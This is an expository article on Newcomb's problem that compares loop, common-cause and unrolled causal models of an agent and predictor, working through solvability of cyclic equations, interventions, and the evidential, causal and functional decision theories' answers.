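# Modelling an agent and a predictor that depend on each other: loop, common cause or unrolled simulation

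## Newcomb's problem and the tools for drawing it

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and goals ought to choose. In it, an agent makes a choice that someone has already predicted. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Most of the debate since then has been about what the agent should do, but the problem also raises a question about modelling. The prediction depends on how the agent decides, and her decision depends partly on what she believes about the predictor, so anyone drawing a causal diagram of the situation has to choose where the arrows go.

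### The plain and the transparent problem

An agent stands in front of two boxes. The small box is transparent and holds $1,000. The large box is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the large box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Some time ago, a predictor studied her and predicted which she would do. It put the million in the large box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. Nothing can change the contents now. The agent knows all of this, and that the predictor is right 99% of the time.

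| | Prediction: one box | Prediction: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick gave no percentage. In a short restatement of the problem, printed in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (*Scientific American*, 1974), the agent has only "enormous confidence" in the predictor. Nozick added that the predictor puts no money in the large box if it foresees the agent leaving her choice to a random event. The 99% figure comes from later statements of the problem, such as the one in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017).

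Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defines accuracy as the chance that the prediction matches the act, and takes this chance to be the same whichever act it is. The share of all predictions that come out right is a poor measure because a predictor with no skill can score highly on it. If 99 people in 100 take both boxes and the predictor predicts "two boxes" for everyone, it is right 99% of the time, but a one-boxer would find the large box empty every time. Let D be the agent's act and P the prediction, each equal to 1 or 2 for the number of boxes. Accuracy, a, is then Pr(P = 1 | D = 1), and also Pr(P = 2 | D = 2), where the bar means "given that". In the running example, a = 0.99.

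People disagree about the answer and tend to be sure of their own. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to Gardner's column to resolve the paradox, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Five proposed ways to cheat, 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four said the predictor could not exist. Newcomb himself would have taken one box. Benford (2010), who worked with him, recalls him asking why anyone would fight a God-like being. Neal counts 57 years of debate without a consensus.

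In the transparent Newcomb problem both boxes are see-through, so the agent knows whether the large box is full before she chooses. Yudkowsky and Soares credit this version to Gary Drescher (2006). Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) traces it to an earlier variant by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, in which the agent opens the large box before deciding whether to take the thousand. (Greene also warns that some philosophers use "transparent" differently, for an agent whom others can predict.) The predictor's rule needs more care here than in the plain problem, because the agent's choice can depend on what she sees. In Drescher's version the predictor fills the large box if and only if it expects the agent to leave the thousand behind *upon seeing the large box full*.

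### Equations, arrows and two ways of supposing

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, each giving that variable's value in terms of its direct causes and chance. A small example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018). Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency, which she can't feel. On days when she has it she usually eats a banana, and on other days she usually doesn't. Let K = 1 stand for the deficiency and B = 1 for the banana. The equations are:

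- K = 1 with chance 0.2, and otherwise K = 0.
- B = K with chance 0.9, and otherwise B = 1 − K.

K appears in the equation for B, so the drawing has an arrow from K to B. B doesn't appear in the equation for K, so there is no arrow back. A model is acyclic when no path of arrows leads from a variable round to itself. Acyclic models are easy to solve: settle K, then B, and so on down the line. Once chance has done its part, exactly one assignment of values satisfies all the equations at once. That assignment is the model's solution. (With a loop in the drawing this guarantee goes, and there may be several solutions or none.)

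Now suppose a colleague sees Cheryl eating a banana and wonders about her potassium. The colleague conditions on B = 1, which means updating the probabilities while leaving every equation in place. The chance of a deficiency and a banana is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the chance of a banana without a deficiency is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. So the probability of a deficiency, given the banana, is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69, up from 0.2 before the colleague saw the banana.

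Suppose instead that the colleague makes Cheryl eat a banana, whatever her potassium level. This is an intervention, written do(B = 1). It replaces the equation for B with the constant 1 and leaves the equation for K unchanged. In the drawing, the arrow into B disappears. The probability of a deficiency stays at 0.2, because eating a banana is not evidence about her potassium when she is forced to do it.

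By contrast, learning that Cheryl has the deficiency and giving her the deficiency both put the chance of a banana at 0.9. In this model, conditioning and intervening give different probabilities only when the inference runs from an effect to its cause.

Suppose the deficiency also causes migraines, with probability 0.9 on days when Cheryl has it and 0.1 on days when she doesn't. Bananas have no effect on migraines. Cheryl gains one unit of value from eating a banana and loses 20 from a migraine. If she conditions on her own act, the probability of a migraine is about 0.65 with the banana and 0.12 without it, so eating scores about −12 and abstaining −2.4. If she instead treats her act as an intervention, the probability is 0.26 either way, so eating scores −4.2 and abstaining −5.2. Conditioning therefore leads her to give up a harmless pleasure because eating the banana would be evidence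 that she will get a migraine.

Three decision theories will come up throughout, and they differ in which of these operations they use and on what:

- Evidential decision theory (EDT): choose the act that is the best news, computed by conditioning on the act.
- Causal decision theory (CDT): choose the act with the best expected effects, computed by intervening on the act.
- Functional decision theory (FDT): choose the output you want from every instance of your decision procedure, the predictor's copy included.

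### The two standard answers

Treat dollars as the measure of value, so that a second thousand is worth as much as the first. An EDT agent conditions on each act in turn:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

She takes one box, and would do so even if the predictor were far less than 99% accurate. If its accuracy is a, one box is worth $1,000,000 × a and both boxes are worth $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − a). The two are equal at a = 0.5005, and above that one box is worth more, so a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough. Many of Gardner's correspondents did this calculation, and Nozick complained that they then saw no problem left to solve. The low threshold also makes the problem less fanciful than it looks, since Neal argues that ordinary statistical patterns in how people choose would support predictors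 this accurate.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that conditioning fails for actions the agent is certain she won't take. The probability of P given D is the probability of both divided by the probability of D, so if she is already certain that she will take both boxes, one-boxing has probability zero and the division is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that in Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent with such an extreme starting belief does whatever she was certain she would do. The $990,000 is available only to an agent who starts out at least slightly uncertain about her choice.

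A CDT agent intervenes on D. The prediction came first, so her drawing has no arrow from D to P, and setting D leaves P alone. Let q be the probability that the prediction was one box. Then:

- One box: q × $1,000,000.
- Both boxes: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one for every value of q. This is the dominance argument in equation form. The payoff table shows it directly, since each payoff in the lower row is $1,000 more than the one above it.

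An agent who is sure that she will take both boxes should set q at 0.01. She then values both boxes at $11,000 and one box at $10,000. Under EDT, two-boxing is also worth $11,000, but one-boxing is worth $990,000. An agent who is sure that she will take one box has q = 0.99. If she calculates by intervening, the act she is about to perform is worth $990,000 and the other one is worth $991,000.

Defenders of CDT accept that one-boxers end up richer. Their usual reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, is that the case is unusual and rewards irrationality. They can also agree that a sensible person would cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, while holding that the act is still a mistake. In their view, the act is evidence about what is in the large box but can't affect it, as with Cheryl's migraine. Nozick drew a similar parallel with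 a man who gives up the academic life he would prefer because scholarly leanings are a sign that he has inherited a fatal gene.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the parallel because a good predictor contains a model of the agent's reasoning, whereas a gene or a potassium deficiency doesn't model anyone's reasoning. Agent and predictor are like two working calculators. Neither causes the other's output, but we would expect both to give the same answer to the same sum. The FDT agent therefore also intervenes, but on the output of her decision procedure, which has arrows to both D and P. Her expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, the same figures as EDT, so she takes one box.

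So the result of an intervention depends on the drawing, and the calculation doesn't show which drawing is right. With no arrow from D to P, two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead. Someone who believed that acts can influence earlier predictions would draw that arrow, and intervening on D would then put one-boxing $979,000 ahead.

In the transparent problem, FDT disagrees with EDT as well as CDT. Once the agent sees a full box, her choice gives her no further evidence about its contents, so conditioning and intervening both give $1,001,000 for taking both boxes and $1,000,000 for taking one. EDT and CDT therefore recommend taking both. FDT recommends leaving the thousand, because agents who would take it seldom get to see a full box.

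### Where the mutual dependence enters

In the plain problem the agent knows only that someone has predicted her. Her beliefs about the predictor affect her decision, but the prediction itself doesn't, so P does not appear in the equation for D. Neal allows a participant to know how the predictor works, and any amount about her own history and mood, only if none of it changes how likely she thinks the predictor is to be right, given her act. A slight circularity remains, because an agent clever enough to follow the argument for two-boxing can also see that the predictor will have followed it, as Yudkowsky and Soares note of their CDT agent. She therefore comes to the boxes expecting the large one to be empty.

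In the transparent problem, the agent sees the outcome of the prediction before she chooses. P now belongs in the equation for D, since what she sees can change what she does. If P also depends on D, the drawing has a cycle. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, give an example in which the predictor fills the box if and only if it expects one-boxing, and the agent takes one box exactly when the million is missing. Every prediction about her is then false, so no predictor could be 99% accurate. They add that the difficulty isn't specifically about causation, because even the statistical claim that act and prediction match 99% of the time fails for such an agent. Drescher's wording avoids this problem by having the predictor ask what she would do on seeing a full box, which is a question about her policy, the rule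 that gives her action for each possible observation.

The hardest case arises when the agent and the predictor can each compute the other. Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who has an artificial agent's source code and uses it to predict the agent perfectly. If the agent also has the researcher's method, each may need the other's answer before producing its own.

Modellers have three ways of representing the dependence between act and prediction. A loop model is a structural causal model in which act and prediction each appear in the other's equation. A common-cause model is acyclic, and in it act and prediction both depend on an earlier or more basic variable, such as the agent's disposition, policy or program. An unrolled model is also acyclic, and it gives each simulation, or each step of reasoning or learning, its own variable, in order.

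## Writing the dependence as a loop and checking for solutions

Written out, a loop model of Newcomb's problem has two equations:

- P = f(D): the prediction depends on the act.
- D = g(P): the act depends on the prediction.

In the transparent problem, g is the rule the agent follows once she has seen the large box. In the plain problem, g is a constant, so only the arrow from D to P is left.

The way to find out how many solutions such a pair has is to try the values.

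### Four agents and a perfect predictor

Start with a predictor that copies the act, so that P = D. With two predictions and two acts, the agent has four possible responses. To test one of them, assume an act, read off the prediction and apply g to it. If the act that comes out is the act that went in, the equations have a solution there. (Such an act is a fixed point of the round trip, a value that the trip returns unchanged.)

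| Agent's response | Equation for D | Solutions | What she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box | D = 1 | D = P = 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Always both boxes | D = 2 | D = P = 2 | $1,000 |
| Match the prediction | D = P | D = P = 1, and D = P = 2 | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Contradict the prediction | D = 3 − P | none | undefined |

MacDermott and colleagues used the contradicting agent to falsify every prediction. If she takes one box, then the prediction was one box and the large box is full, so by her rule she takes both. If she takes both, the large box is empty, so by her rule she takes one.

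The matching agent sounds more reasonable. If she sees the million, she takes it and leaves the thousand, and if she sees an empty box, she takes the thousand as well. Both outcomes satisfy the equations, so the model doesn't determine whether she gets $1,000,000 or $1,000.

Only the models of the two agents who ignore the prediction have exactly one solution, and those models aren't really loops. When a variable has two values, an equation that depends on it must either copy it or swap it. Going once around the loop therefore either returns both values unchanged, which gives two solutions, or swaps them, which gives none. So without chance, a real loop between a two-valued act and a two-valued prediction never has exactly one solution.

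A third value can change that. Ferradini, Gitton and Vilasini (2025), in *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem*, give a loop over the values 0, 1 and 2 in which one variable copies the other, which is twice the first modulo 3. Doubling swaps 1 and 2 and leaves 0 unchanged, so the only solution is for both variables to be 0. In a Newcomb version, 0 could stand for walking away from both boxes. If the agent is predicted to take one box, she takes both, and vice versa, but if she is predicted to walk away, she does. The only consistent outcome is that she leaves with nothing. It would be odd to predict this merely because it is the only solution to the equations.

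### Solvable, unique and simple

*Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) defines the standard terms. A model is solvable if its equations have a solution for almost every setting of the chance terms, meaning all settings except some with total probability zero. It is uniquely solvable if they have exactly one solution for almost every setting. The matching agent's model is solvable but not uniquely solvable, and the contradicting agent's model is not solvable. The paper's opening example of a loop has the same two faults. The equations x₁ = x₂ and x₂ = x₁ hold whenever the two variables are equal, and changing the first to x₁ = x₂ + 1 leaves no solution.

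A simple model meets the stronger condition that the equations for any subset of its variables have exactly one solution for each setting of the other variables. All acyclic models are simple, and so are some models with loops.

The phrase "any values you like" includes values that the model would never produce without intervention. Suppose the agent has a mood, C, which is either calm or contrary. When calm, she takes one box whatever the prediction, and when contrary, she does the opposite of what was predicted. Her mood is in fact calm, so the model has exactly one solution, D = P = 1. Under the intervention do(C = contrary), the equations for D and P have no solution, so the original model was uniquely solvable but not simple. Bongers and colleagues prove that any intervention on a simple model gives another simple model, so simple models can't fail in this way.

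Interventions can also create solutions. Force the contradicting agent to take one box, and her unsolvable pair of equations becomes D = 1 and P = D, which is as solvable as anything could be. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, have an example in which both things happen in turn:

- x₁ = x₂ + e₁
- x₂ = x₁ + x₃ + e₂
- x₃ = −x₁ + e₃

The e's are independent, normally distributed chance terms. Without intervention, the model has a solution, because the −x₁ in the third equation cancels the x₁ in the second and leaves x₂ = e₂ + e₃. Setting x₃ to 1 removes the cancellation. The first two equations then require x₁ = x₁ + 1 + e₁ + e₂, which holds only if e₁ + e₂ = −1, an event with probability zero. Intervening again to set x₂ to 1 cuts the remaining loop, so the model has a solution again.

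### Errors don't help

The running example allows an error rate of 1%, so we can check whether the problem comes from assuming a perfect predictor. Let each equation have its own error, which flips its output with probability 0.01, independently of the other. The predictor then sometimes misreads the agent, and the agent sometimes fails to respond as she intends.

| Errors | Chance | Matching agent | Contradicting agent |
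|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9801 | two solutions | none |
| Predictor's only | 0.0099 | none | two solutions |
| Agent's only | 0.0099 | none | two solutions |
| Both | 0.0001 | two solutions | none |

Each error adds one swap to the round trip. The matching agent's trip has no swaps of its own, so she has solutions when there are no errors or two. The contradicting agent's trip already has one swap, so she has solutions only when exactly one error cancels it. Neither agent has a unique solution in any row of the table.

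With a perfect predictor, the matching agent always had a solution. With noise, she has none in 1.98% of cases, which is enough to make her model unsolvable. The contradicting agent, who never had a solution with a perfect predictor, now has two in the same 1.98% of cases.

Ferradini and colleagues analyse this same pair of equations, with bits in place of boxes, and propose a way to get probabilities from it. They list every solution for every setting of the errors, weight each solution by the probability of its error setting, and divide by the total weight so that the weights add up to one. Settings with no solution drop out. The total weight is the average number of solutions, which is 1.9604 for the matching agent and 0.0396 for the contradicting one. The rule gives no probabilities only when this total is zero, as it is for the contradicting agent and a perfect predictor.

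The rule changes Newcomb's problem by altering the predictor's accuracy. The matching agent's predictor is now right in 0.9801/0.9802 of cases, or about 99.99%, and the contradicting agent's is right exactly half the time. Both models assumed a 1% error rate, but neither result matches it, because the cases without solutions, which the rule discards, are not a fair sample of the errors. The rule also makes the errors dependent. In every case that remains for the matching agent, either both parties slip or neither does. Ferradini and colleagues point out this correlation and attribute it to the consistency requirement, which filters the chance terms. This is a reasonable way to define a distribution, but if the predictor finished yesterday and the agent slips today, it would take a remarkable run of coincidences for their errors to line up this way.

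When both solutions survive, a modeller must also decide how to divide the probability between them. For a bare copy loop, the existing literature accepts any division, and the rule of Ferradini and colleagues makes it equal. Under an equal division, a matching agent who faces a perfect predictor would receive $500,500 on average. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (Dadgostari and Nazemi, 2026) instead makes the rule for selecting among equilibria a declared part of the model, which a modeller can even intervene on. The matching agent then receives $1,000,000 if the rule selects the better solution and $1,000 if it selects the worse one. Declaring the rule is more transparent than leaving it implicit, but nothing in Newcomb's story determines which rule to declare.

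### From acts to chances

Another repair replaces definite acts and predictions with chances. Let q be the chance that the agent takes one box and p the chance that the predictor says she will. A one-boxer gets the prediction "one box" 99% of the time and a two-boxer gets it 1% of the time, so p = 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q), which simplifies to p = 0.01 + 0.98q. The contradicting agent takes one box exactly when the prediction is two boxes, so q = 1 − p. Substituting the second equation into the first:

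- p = 0.01 + 0.98(1 − p) = 0.99 − 0.98p
- 1.98p = 0.99
- p = 0.5, and so q = 0.5

The agent who had no solution now has exactly one. Some solution was bound to exist, because a continuous curve that takes chances to chances must somewhere return the chance it was given. (Reflective oracles, a device for agents who try to compute one another's outputs, rely on a similar step.)

But look at what happens on each occasion. The agent sees the prediction and does the opposite, so every single prediction is wrong. Half of the predictions are "one box" and half of the acts are one-boxing, as the equations require, and the two never coincide:

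| | Predictor 99% accurate | Contradicting agent |
|---|---|---|
| One box predicted, one taken | 49.5% | 0% |
| Two predicted, two taken | 49.5% | 0% |
| One predicted, two taken | 0.5% | 50% |
| Two predicted, one taken | 0.5% | 50% |

The equation for p came from the assumption that prediction and act match 99% of the time, which is an assumption about pairs. With only p and q as variables, the model no longer represents pairs, so nothing in it enforces that assumption. For the matching agent, the equation is q = p and the only solution is again one half, though the predictor is right about her every time. The chances are therefore the same whether the predictor is always right about the agent or always wrong.

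The half-and-half solution fits an agent who never sees the prediction, knows only its probability, and tosses a coin, provided the predictor can foresee the toss 99% of the time. Both the probabilities and the accuracy then match the stated values. But she isn't the contradicting agent of the transparent problem, and under Nozick's rule about random choices she would find the large box empty.

The usual checks on a loop don't catch the mistake either. Saha, Rathore and Garain (2025), in *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions*, prove that a loop is simple if one pass through its equations always shrinks the distance between two assignments by at least some fixed proportion. Suppose the contradicting agent fails to contradict the prediction 1% of the time, so that q = 0.99 − 0.98p. Each pass then multiplies the size of every difference by 0.98, so the condition holds. The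 model has one solution, still at one half, and it still has exactly one if a variable is fixed, or an equation is shifted or rescaled by a factor no larger than one. The loop passes these checks even though the predictor is right about this agent only 1% of the time.

### Intervening on the act

A decision-maker who uses causal decision theory doesn't need the loop to have a solution as it stands. She needs it to have one after she intervenes on her act. That is a much easier demand to meet, since do(D = 1) deletes the equation D = g(P), whatever g was. The equation for the prediction stays where it is, with the act inside it, so the prediction follows the act:

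- do(D = 1): the prediction is one box with chance 0.99, and taking one box is worth $990,000.
- do(D = 2): the prediction is one box with chance 0.01, and taking both is worth $11,000.

Under the loop model, all four agents, including the contradicting one, should therefore take one box. CDT's method here gives the same two figures as EDT. An acyclic graph with a single arrow from D to P also gives these figures, so the result depends entirely on that arrow, not on the loop.

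In the transparent problem the recommendation is less stable, because the agent has also seen the box, and two standard ways of using that observation give opposite advice. Say she sees a million dollars in it. The first method is to intervene on her choice and then condition on P = 1, which puts taking both boxes $1,000 ahead, as before. The second is to ask what would have happened had she acted differently. Bongers and colleagues answer such questions with a twin model, which adds a second copy of every variable and uses the same chance terms for both copies. Suppose the agent always takes one box. She can infer from the full box that the predictor made no error about her. In the twin she takes both boxes and the predictor again makes no error, so the large box is empty and she gets only $1,000. By this method she should leave the thousand.

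Work on cyclic models since 2020 has turned up a further difficulty, which is that do(X = x) can be ambiguous. Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, explains it with a bathtub whose tap is running and whose drain is open. At equilibrium the outflow equals the inflow, the outflow depends on the drain and the water pressure, and the pressure depends on the depth. In convenient units, let the inflow be 3, the drain area 1 and gravity 10. The pressure is then 9 and the depth 0.9. Someone wants to set the depth to 0.4, and can do it in at least three ways:

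| How to set the depth to 0.4 | Equation replaced | Pressure | Outflow through the drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the tub down so that it overflows | outflow equals inflow | 4 | 2 |
| Disable the drain and reroute the inflow | outflow depends on drain and pressure | 4 | 3 |
| Seal the tub at that height, completely full | pressure depends on depth | 9 | 3 |

All three interventions fix the same variable at the same value, but they affect the other variables differently. Mooij concludes that specifying an intervention requires naming the equation it replaces as well as the variable it sets. Some combinations of equation and variable leave no solution. For example, tampering with the drain can't fix the outflow as long as outflow must equal inflow.

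The Newcomb loop has a version of this. Suppose someone wants the contradicting agent to take one box. He could force her to take it, which replaces her equation. The prediction then follows her act, the large box is full, and she gets $1,000,000. Or he could tamper with the predictor so that it shows her the prediction "two boxes", which replaces the predictor's equation. She then takes one box of her own accord, but the large box is empty and she gets nothing. The ordinary do(D = 1) is the first intervention, because D = g(P) is the agent's own equation. A modeller who has written down only that act and prediction agree, without saying which equation is the agent's and which is the predictor's, can't tell the two interventions apart.

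Dadgostari and Nazemi use a test that would have caught most of these cases. In their framework, an intervention consists of editing a declared part of the model and solving the whole system again. It counts as well defined when every part of the edited system that feeds back on itself has exactly one solution. Forcing the agent's act passes this test, but making a calm agent contrary does not.

### Can the act have an arrow to the prediction?

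An experiment could test the arrow from D to P, read as an ordinary causal claim. After the boxes are filled, a bystander tosses a coin, whose result nobody could have foreseen, and moves the agent's hand according to it. If the arrow is right, the earlier prediction will match the coin 99% of the time, which would mean that a coin tossed today affects what was in a box yesterday. Otherwise, the prediction will match the coin about half the time, however well the predictor knows the agent.

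Few people who write about the problem accept that. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) leaves out the arrow from act to prediction and calls such an effect logically impossible, since the prediction comes first. "Logically" seems too strong, because a story with backward causation can be consistent, as the loop model is when the agent always takes one box. But a modeller who draws the arrow has changed the story. Neal recounts two attempts to take backward causation seriously. McKay (2004) wondered whether someone facing a perfect predictor might have reason to believe that her act influences the past, but decided that backward causation brought too many new problems and turned to the possibility of cheating instead. Schmidt (1998) argued that a highly accurate predictor is best seen as a case of backward causation, though Neal doubts that Schmidt's scenario involves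 backward causation in the ordinary sense.

The predictor's record doesn't establish the causal direction between prediction and act, because agreement between two variables is symmetric. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (Blom, van Diepen and Mooij, 2020) illustrates this with a room and its thermometer. The equation "temperature equals reading" doesn't by itself imply which causes which. The direction comes from background knowledge about which of the two is set from outside. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Kalinin, 2026) makes a similar point about the gas law, where pressure and volume have no causal direction between them until someone fixes one and specifies which quantity adjusts. "Prediction and act agree 99% of the time" is an equation of this type, and the background knowledge in Newcomb's problem is that the prediction was fixed first.

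Loops in other fields usually have a reading that makes them harmless. As Saha and colleagues describe it, cyclic equations can stand for update rules that run over and over, or for the resting state of a process in continuous time. In a market, price affects demand and demand affects the next price. Kalinin regards loops at a single instant, at least in physical systems where influences take time to travel, as a result of leaving time out, and puts time back to get an acyclic model. Try this with Newcomb's problem. The prediction at noon affects the act at one o'clock, which gives the arrow from P to D. The act at one o'clock would need a later prediction to affect, and there isn't one, since the predictor moves once and never revises. (If the agent's expectations about the predictor change as she deliberates, there is something to update repeatedly, but the steps then belong in the model.)

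There is a better case for the arrow from D to P than a belief in backward causation. An agent chooses by modelling where each act would lead. Her model of the future comes before the act and helps to produce it, so in a loose sense something later affects something earlier whenever anyone makes a plan. The predictor also models her choice, so a rough version of the choice exists before anyone fills the box, and the contents depend on it. A physicist tracking every atom would put the filling before the act, but for the agent the choice comes first, and she would do badly to deliberate as though nothing depended on it. On this view both orderings can be right, and the arrow from D to P represents the agent's.

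The starting point is hard to deny, but it doesn't readily support the conclusion, because nobody has explained where the second ordering comes from or how an agent could learn it. The argument also needs an arrow from the rough version of the choice to the detailed act. The rough version is a simplification of the detailed act, so the usual convention would draw the arrow the other way. A modeller could stipulate the direction the argument needs, but then she could just as well add a second copy of the rough version after the act, and the diagram would not show which copy the predictor had used.

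Plans can also rest on mistakes. A driver whose journey ends in a crash set out because of her model of the journey, not the journey itself. Similarly, the thing that exists before the box is filled is a model of the agent's choice, or whatever state of the agent the predictor built it from, whereas D stands for what she does on the day. If the argument succeeds, it therefore supports an arrow into P from something earlier than D. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn reads the backward arrow in roughly this way, as shorthand for such an earlier state. If that state has its own variable, the arrow can start there and there is no loop to solve.

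## Making a disposition or a decision the common cause

If neither the act nor the prediction causes the other, something else has to explain why they match 99% of the time. Under Reichenbach's common cause principle, two correlated things share a cause when neither causes the other. In Newcomb's problem, that cause would be some state of the agent that exists before anyone fills the box. The predictor detects this state, which later leads the agent to act as she does. *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) compares two graphs built this way that support opposite choices.

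Both graphs separate the agent's decision from her act. The act, D, is what she physically does. The decision, D*, is the state of mind that ends in an intention to do it, including the beliefs and desires behind that intention. Spohn complains that most of the literature uses a single node for both.

- Eells's graph: P ← X → D* → D. An unknown factor, X, causes the prediction and the decision, and the decision causes the act.
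- Spohn's graph: P ← D* → D. The decision causes both the prediction and the act.

Neither graph has a loop, so each model always has exactly one solution.

### An unknown factor behind the decision

The philosopher Ellery Eells thought that taking both boxes was correct, and in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982) he argues that conditional expected utility, rightly applied, recommends it. Most people who agreed with him about taking both boxes concluded that EDT must be wrong.

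To see how, let X be 1 or 2 with equal chance, and think of it as a temperament that inclines people towards one box or two. The predictor reads X exactly, so P = X. The decision follows X with chance 0.99, and for now everyone does what she has decided. Out of 1,000 agents:

| | Decide on one box | Decide on both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 (large box full) | 495 | 5 |
| X = 2 (large box empty) | 5 | 495 |

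Of the 500 who take one box, 495 find the million, so the predictor's accuracy is 0.99. An EDT agent who knows only these figures still takes one box.

But she may know more about herself than that. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, imagines that she feels a tickle in her little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once she knows whether she feels the tickle, the probability of a full box is the same whichever act she chooses, so the tickle screens off the prediction from the act.

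Nobody expects a tickle like that in practice, but Eells argued that a thoughtful agent always has knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, which serves the same purpose and is called a metatickle. He assumes that the unknown factor can influence a rational person's act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make that act look best. If she knows those beliefs and desires, she learns nothing more about X from her act.

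To check this with numbers, suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of slipping and doing the opposite of what she decided, whatever her X. Without slips, nobody would decide on one box and take both, so a probability conditional on that combination would be undefined. Among agents who decided on one box, 99% have X = 1. Because slips don't depend on X, the figure is also 99% among those who slipped and took both. Among agents who decided on both boxes, 1% have X = 1, whether or not they slipped.

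| What she knows she has decided | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

The act is no longer evidence about the prediction, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more in each row. EDT now gives the same figures that CDT gave for an agent who was sure what she would do.

The first row has a problem, though, because an agent who knows she has decided on one box learns that she would do better to take both. This gives her a reason to revise the decision that was supposed to do the screening. Huttegger points out that Eells's basic argument leaves open whether the relevant beliefs are those she starts with or those she ends with. Richard Jeffrey, who founded modern EDT, placed them at the end of deliberation. Brian Skyrms then showed that an EDT agent who keeps revising may never reach two-boxing,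 a problem with the steps of deliberation rather than with the graph.

An agent might also learn X itself. *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger 2019) describes a game show whose oracle is right 99% of the time. The oracle asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, and she is. She takes both boxes and finds the large one empty. The story is meant to favour one-boxing. Neal replies that she could have worked out beforehand that the large box was empty, because she knew that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes and that the oracle had no other information about her. In the terms of Eells's graph, she knew that X = 2. She got $1,000 by taking both boxes and would have got nothing by taking only the large one.

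### Slips, and agents who accept the argument

Eells's argument works only if the agent's slips between choice and act are random. According to Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, it assumes that a rational agent's choices come only from her beliefs, desires and deliberation, that she is aware of these, and that any tendency to slip is symmetric. Armendt concentrates on the slips, using an example from Bas van Fraassen in which two prisoners, held apart, each choose whether to inform on the other. They think alike and tend to slip alike. Even a prisoner who knows his own mind perfectly learns something about the other from what he ends up doing, because his slips don't come from his beliefs and desires.

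The same thing can happen with the boxes. Suppose that X affects the agent's hand as well as her decision. Agents who have decided on both boxes slip and take only one with chance 0.1 if X = 1, but with chance 0.001 if X = 2. Take 100,000 agents who have decided on both:

- 1,000 of them have X = 1, and 100 of these slip.
- 99,000 have X = 2, and 99 of these slip.

So 199 agents end up with one box, and 100 of them find a million in it. The expected payoff conditional on taking one box is about $502,500. Of the 99,801 who take both as planned, 900 find the million, so the expected payoff conditional on taking both is about $10,000. EDT again recommends one box, this time to an agent who knows that she has decided to take both.

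Armendt states a condition that would rule this out. For an agent who knows her beliefs and desires but has not yet chosen, choosing one box and then taking both must be exactly as probable as choosing both and then taking one, whether the large box is full or empty. These slips then cancel out, and her act gives no more evidence about the box's contents than her choice did.

Eells and Sober defend a requirement of this kind in *Common Causes and Decision Theory* (1986). They had already dropped one assumption of Eells's book, that the common cause forms a conjunctive fork with its effects, which means roughly that the effects are independent given the cause. Their new defence rests on what rational deliberation involves. If an agent thinks her act will end up agreeing with the correlation however she deliberates, they argue, she shouldn't regard her situation as one for decision theory at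 all, and bad advice from EDT is no fault of the theory. Armendt answers that slips can be skewed without making the act inevitable. The example supports him, since even the agents with X = 1 do what they decided nine times out of ten, so advice about what to decide is worth having. Eells's argument therefore brings EDT into line with CDT in many cases, but not all.

CDT recommends taking both boxes even without the argument. In Eells's graph, an intervention on the decision cuts the arrow from X to D* and doesn't change the prediction. The large box is full with probability 0.5 either way, so the expected value of taking one box is $500,000 and that of taking both is $501,000.

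Those two figures are too optimistic, however. Suppose 1,000 agents find the case for two-boxing so convincing that they would take both boxes whatever their X. If X is still evenly split among them, the predictor is wrong about 500 of them, though it is supposed to be 99% accurate about people who take both boxes. Neal remarks that perfectly rational participants would all choose alike, which would make prediction trivial, and that much of a real predictor's skill would be in telling which method of deciding each person uses. So X should include whatever makes someone receptive to the case for two-boxing. An agent who finds that case convincing should then expect an empty box, and about $11,000 rather than $501,000.

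### The decision itself as the cause

Spohn was an "ardent two-boxer" from 1976. For years he accepted the usual reply that the problem rewards irrationality, but he came to think this reply was self-pitying. His proposal, which he calls "shamefully simple", replaces the obscure factor in Eells's graph with the decision.

Suppose the predictor reads the agent's decision with accuracy 0.99, and the agent then does what she has decided. The decision comes before the prediction, so the arrow between them runs forwards in time. Deciding on one box causes the predictor to fill it, so the agent can compare the effects of the two decisions with an ordinary CDT calculation. Deciding on one box is worth $990,000 and deciding on both is worth $11,000, the same figures that EDT gave for the acts in the plain problem. She therefore decides on one box and takes it.

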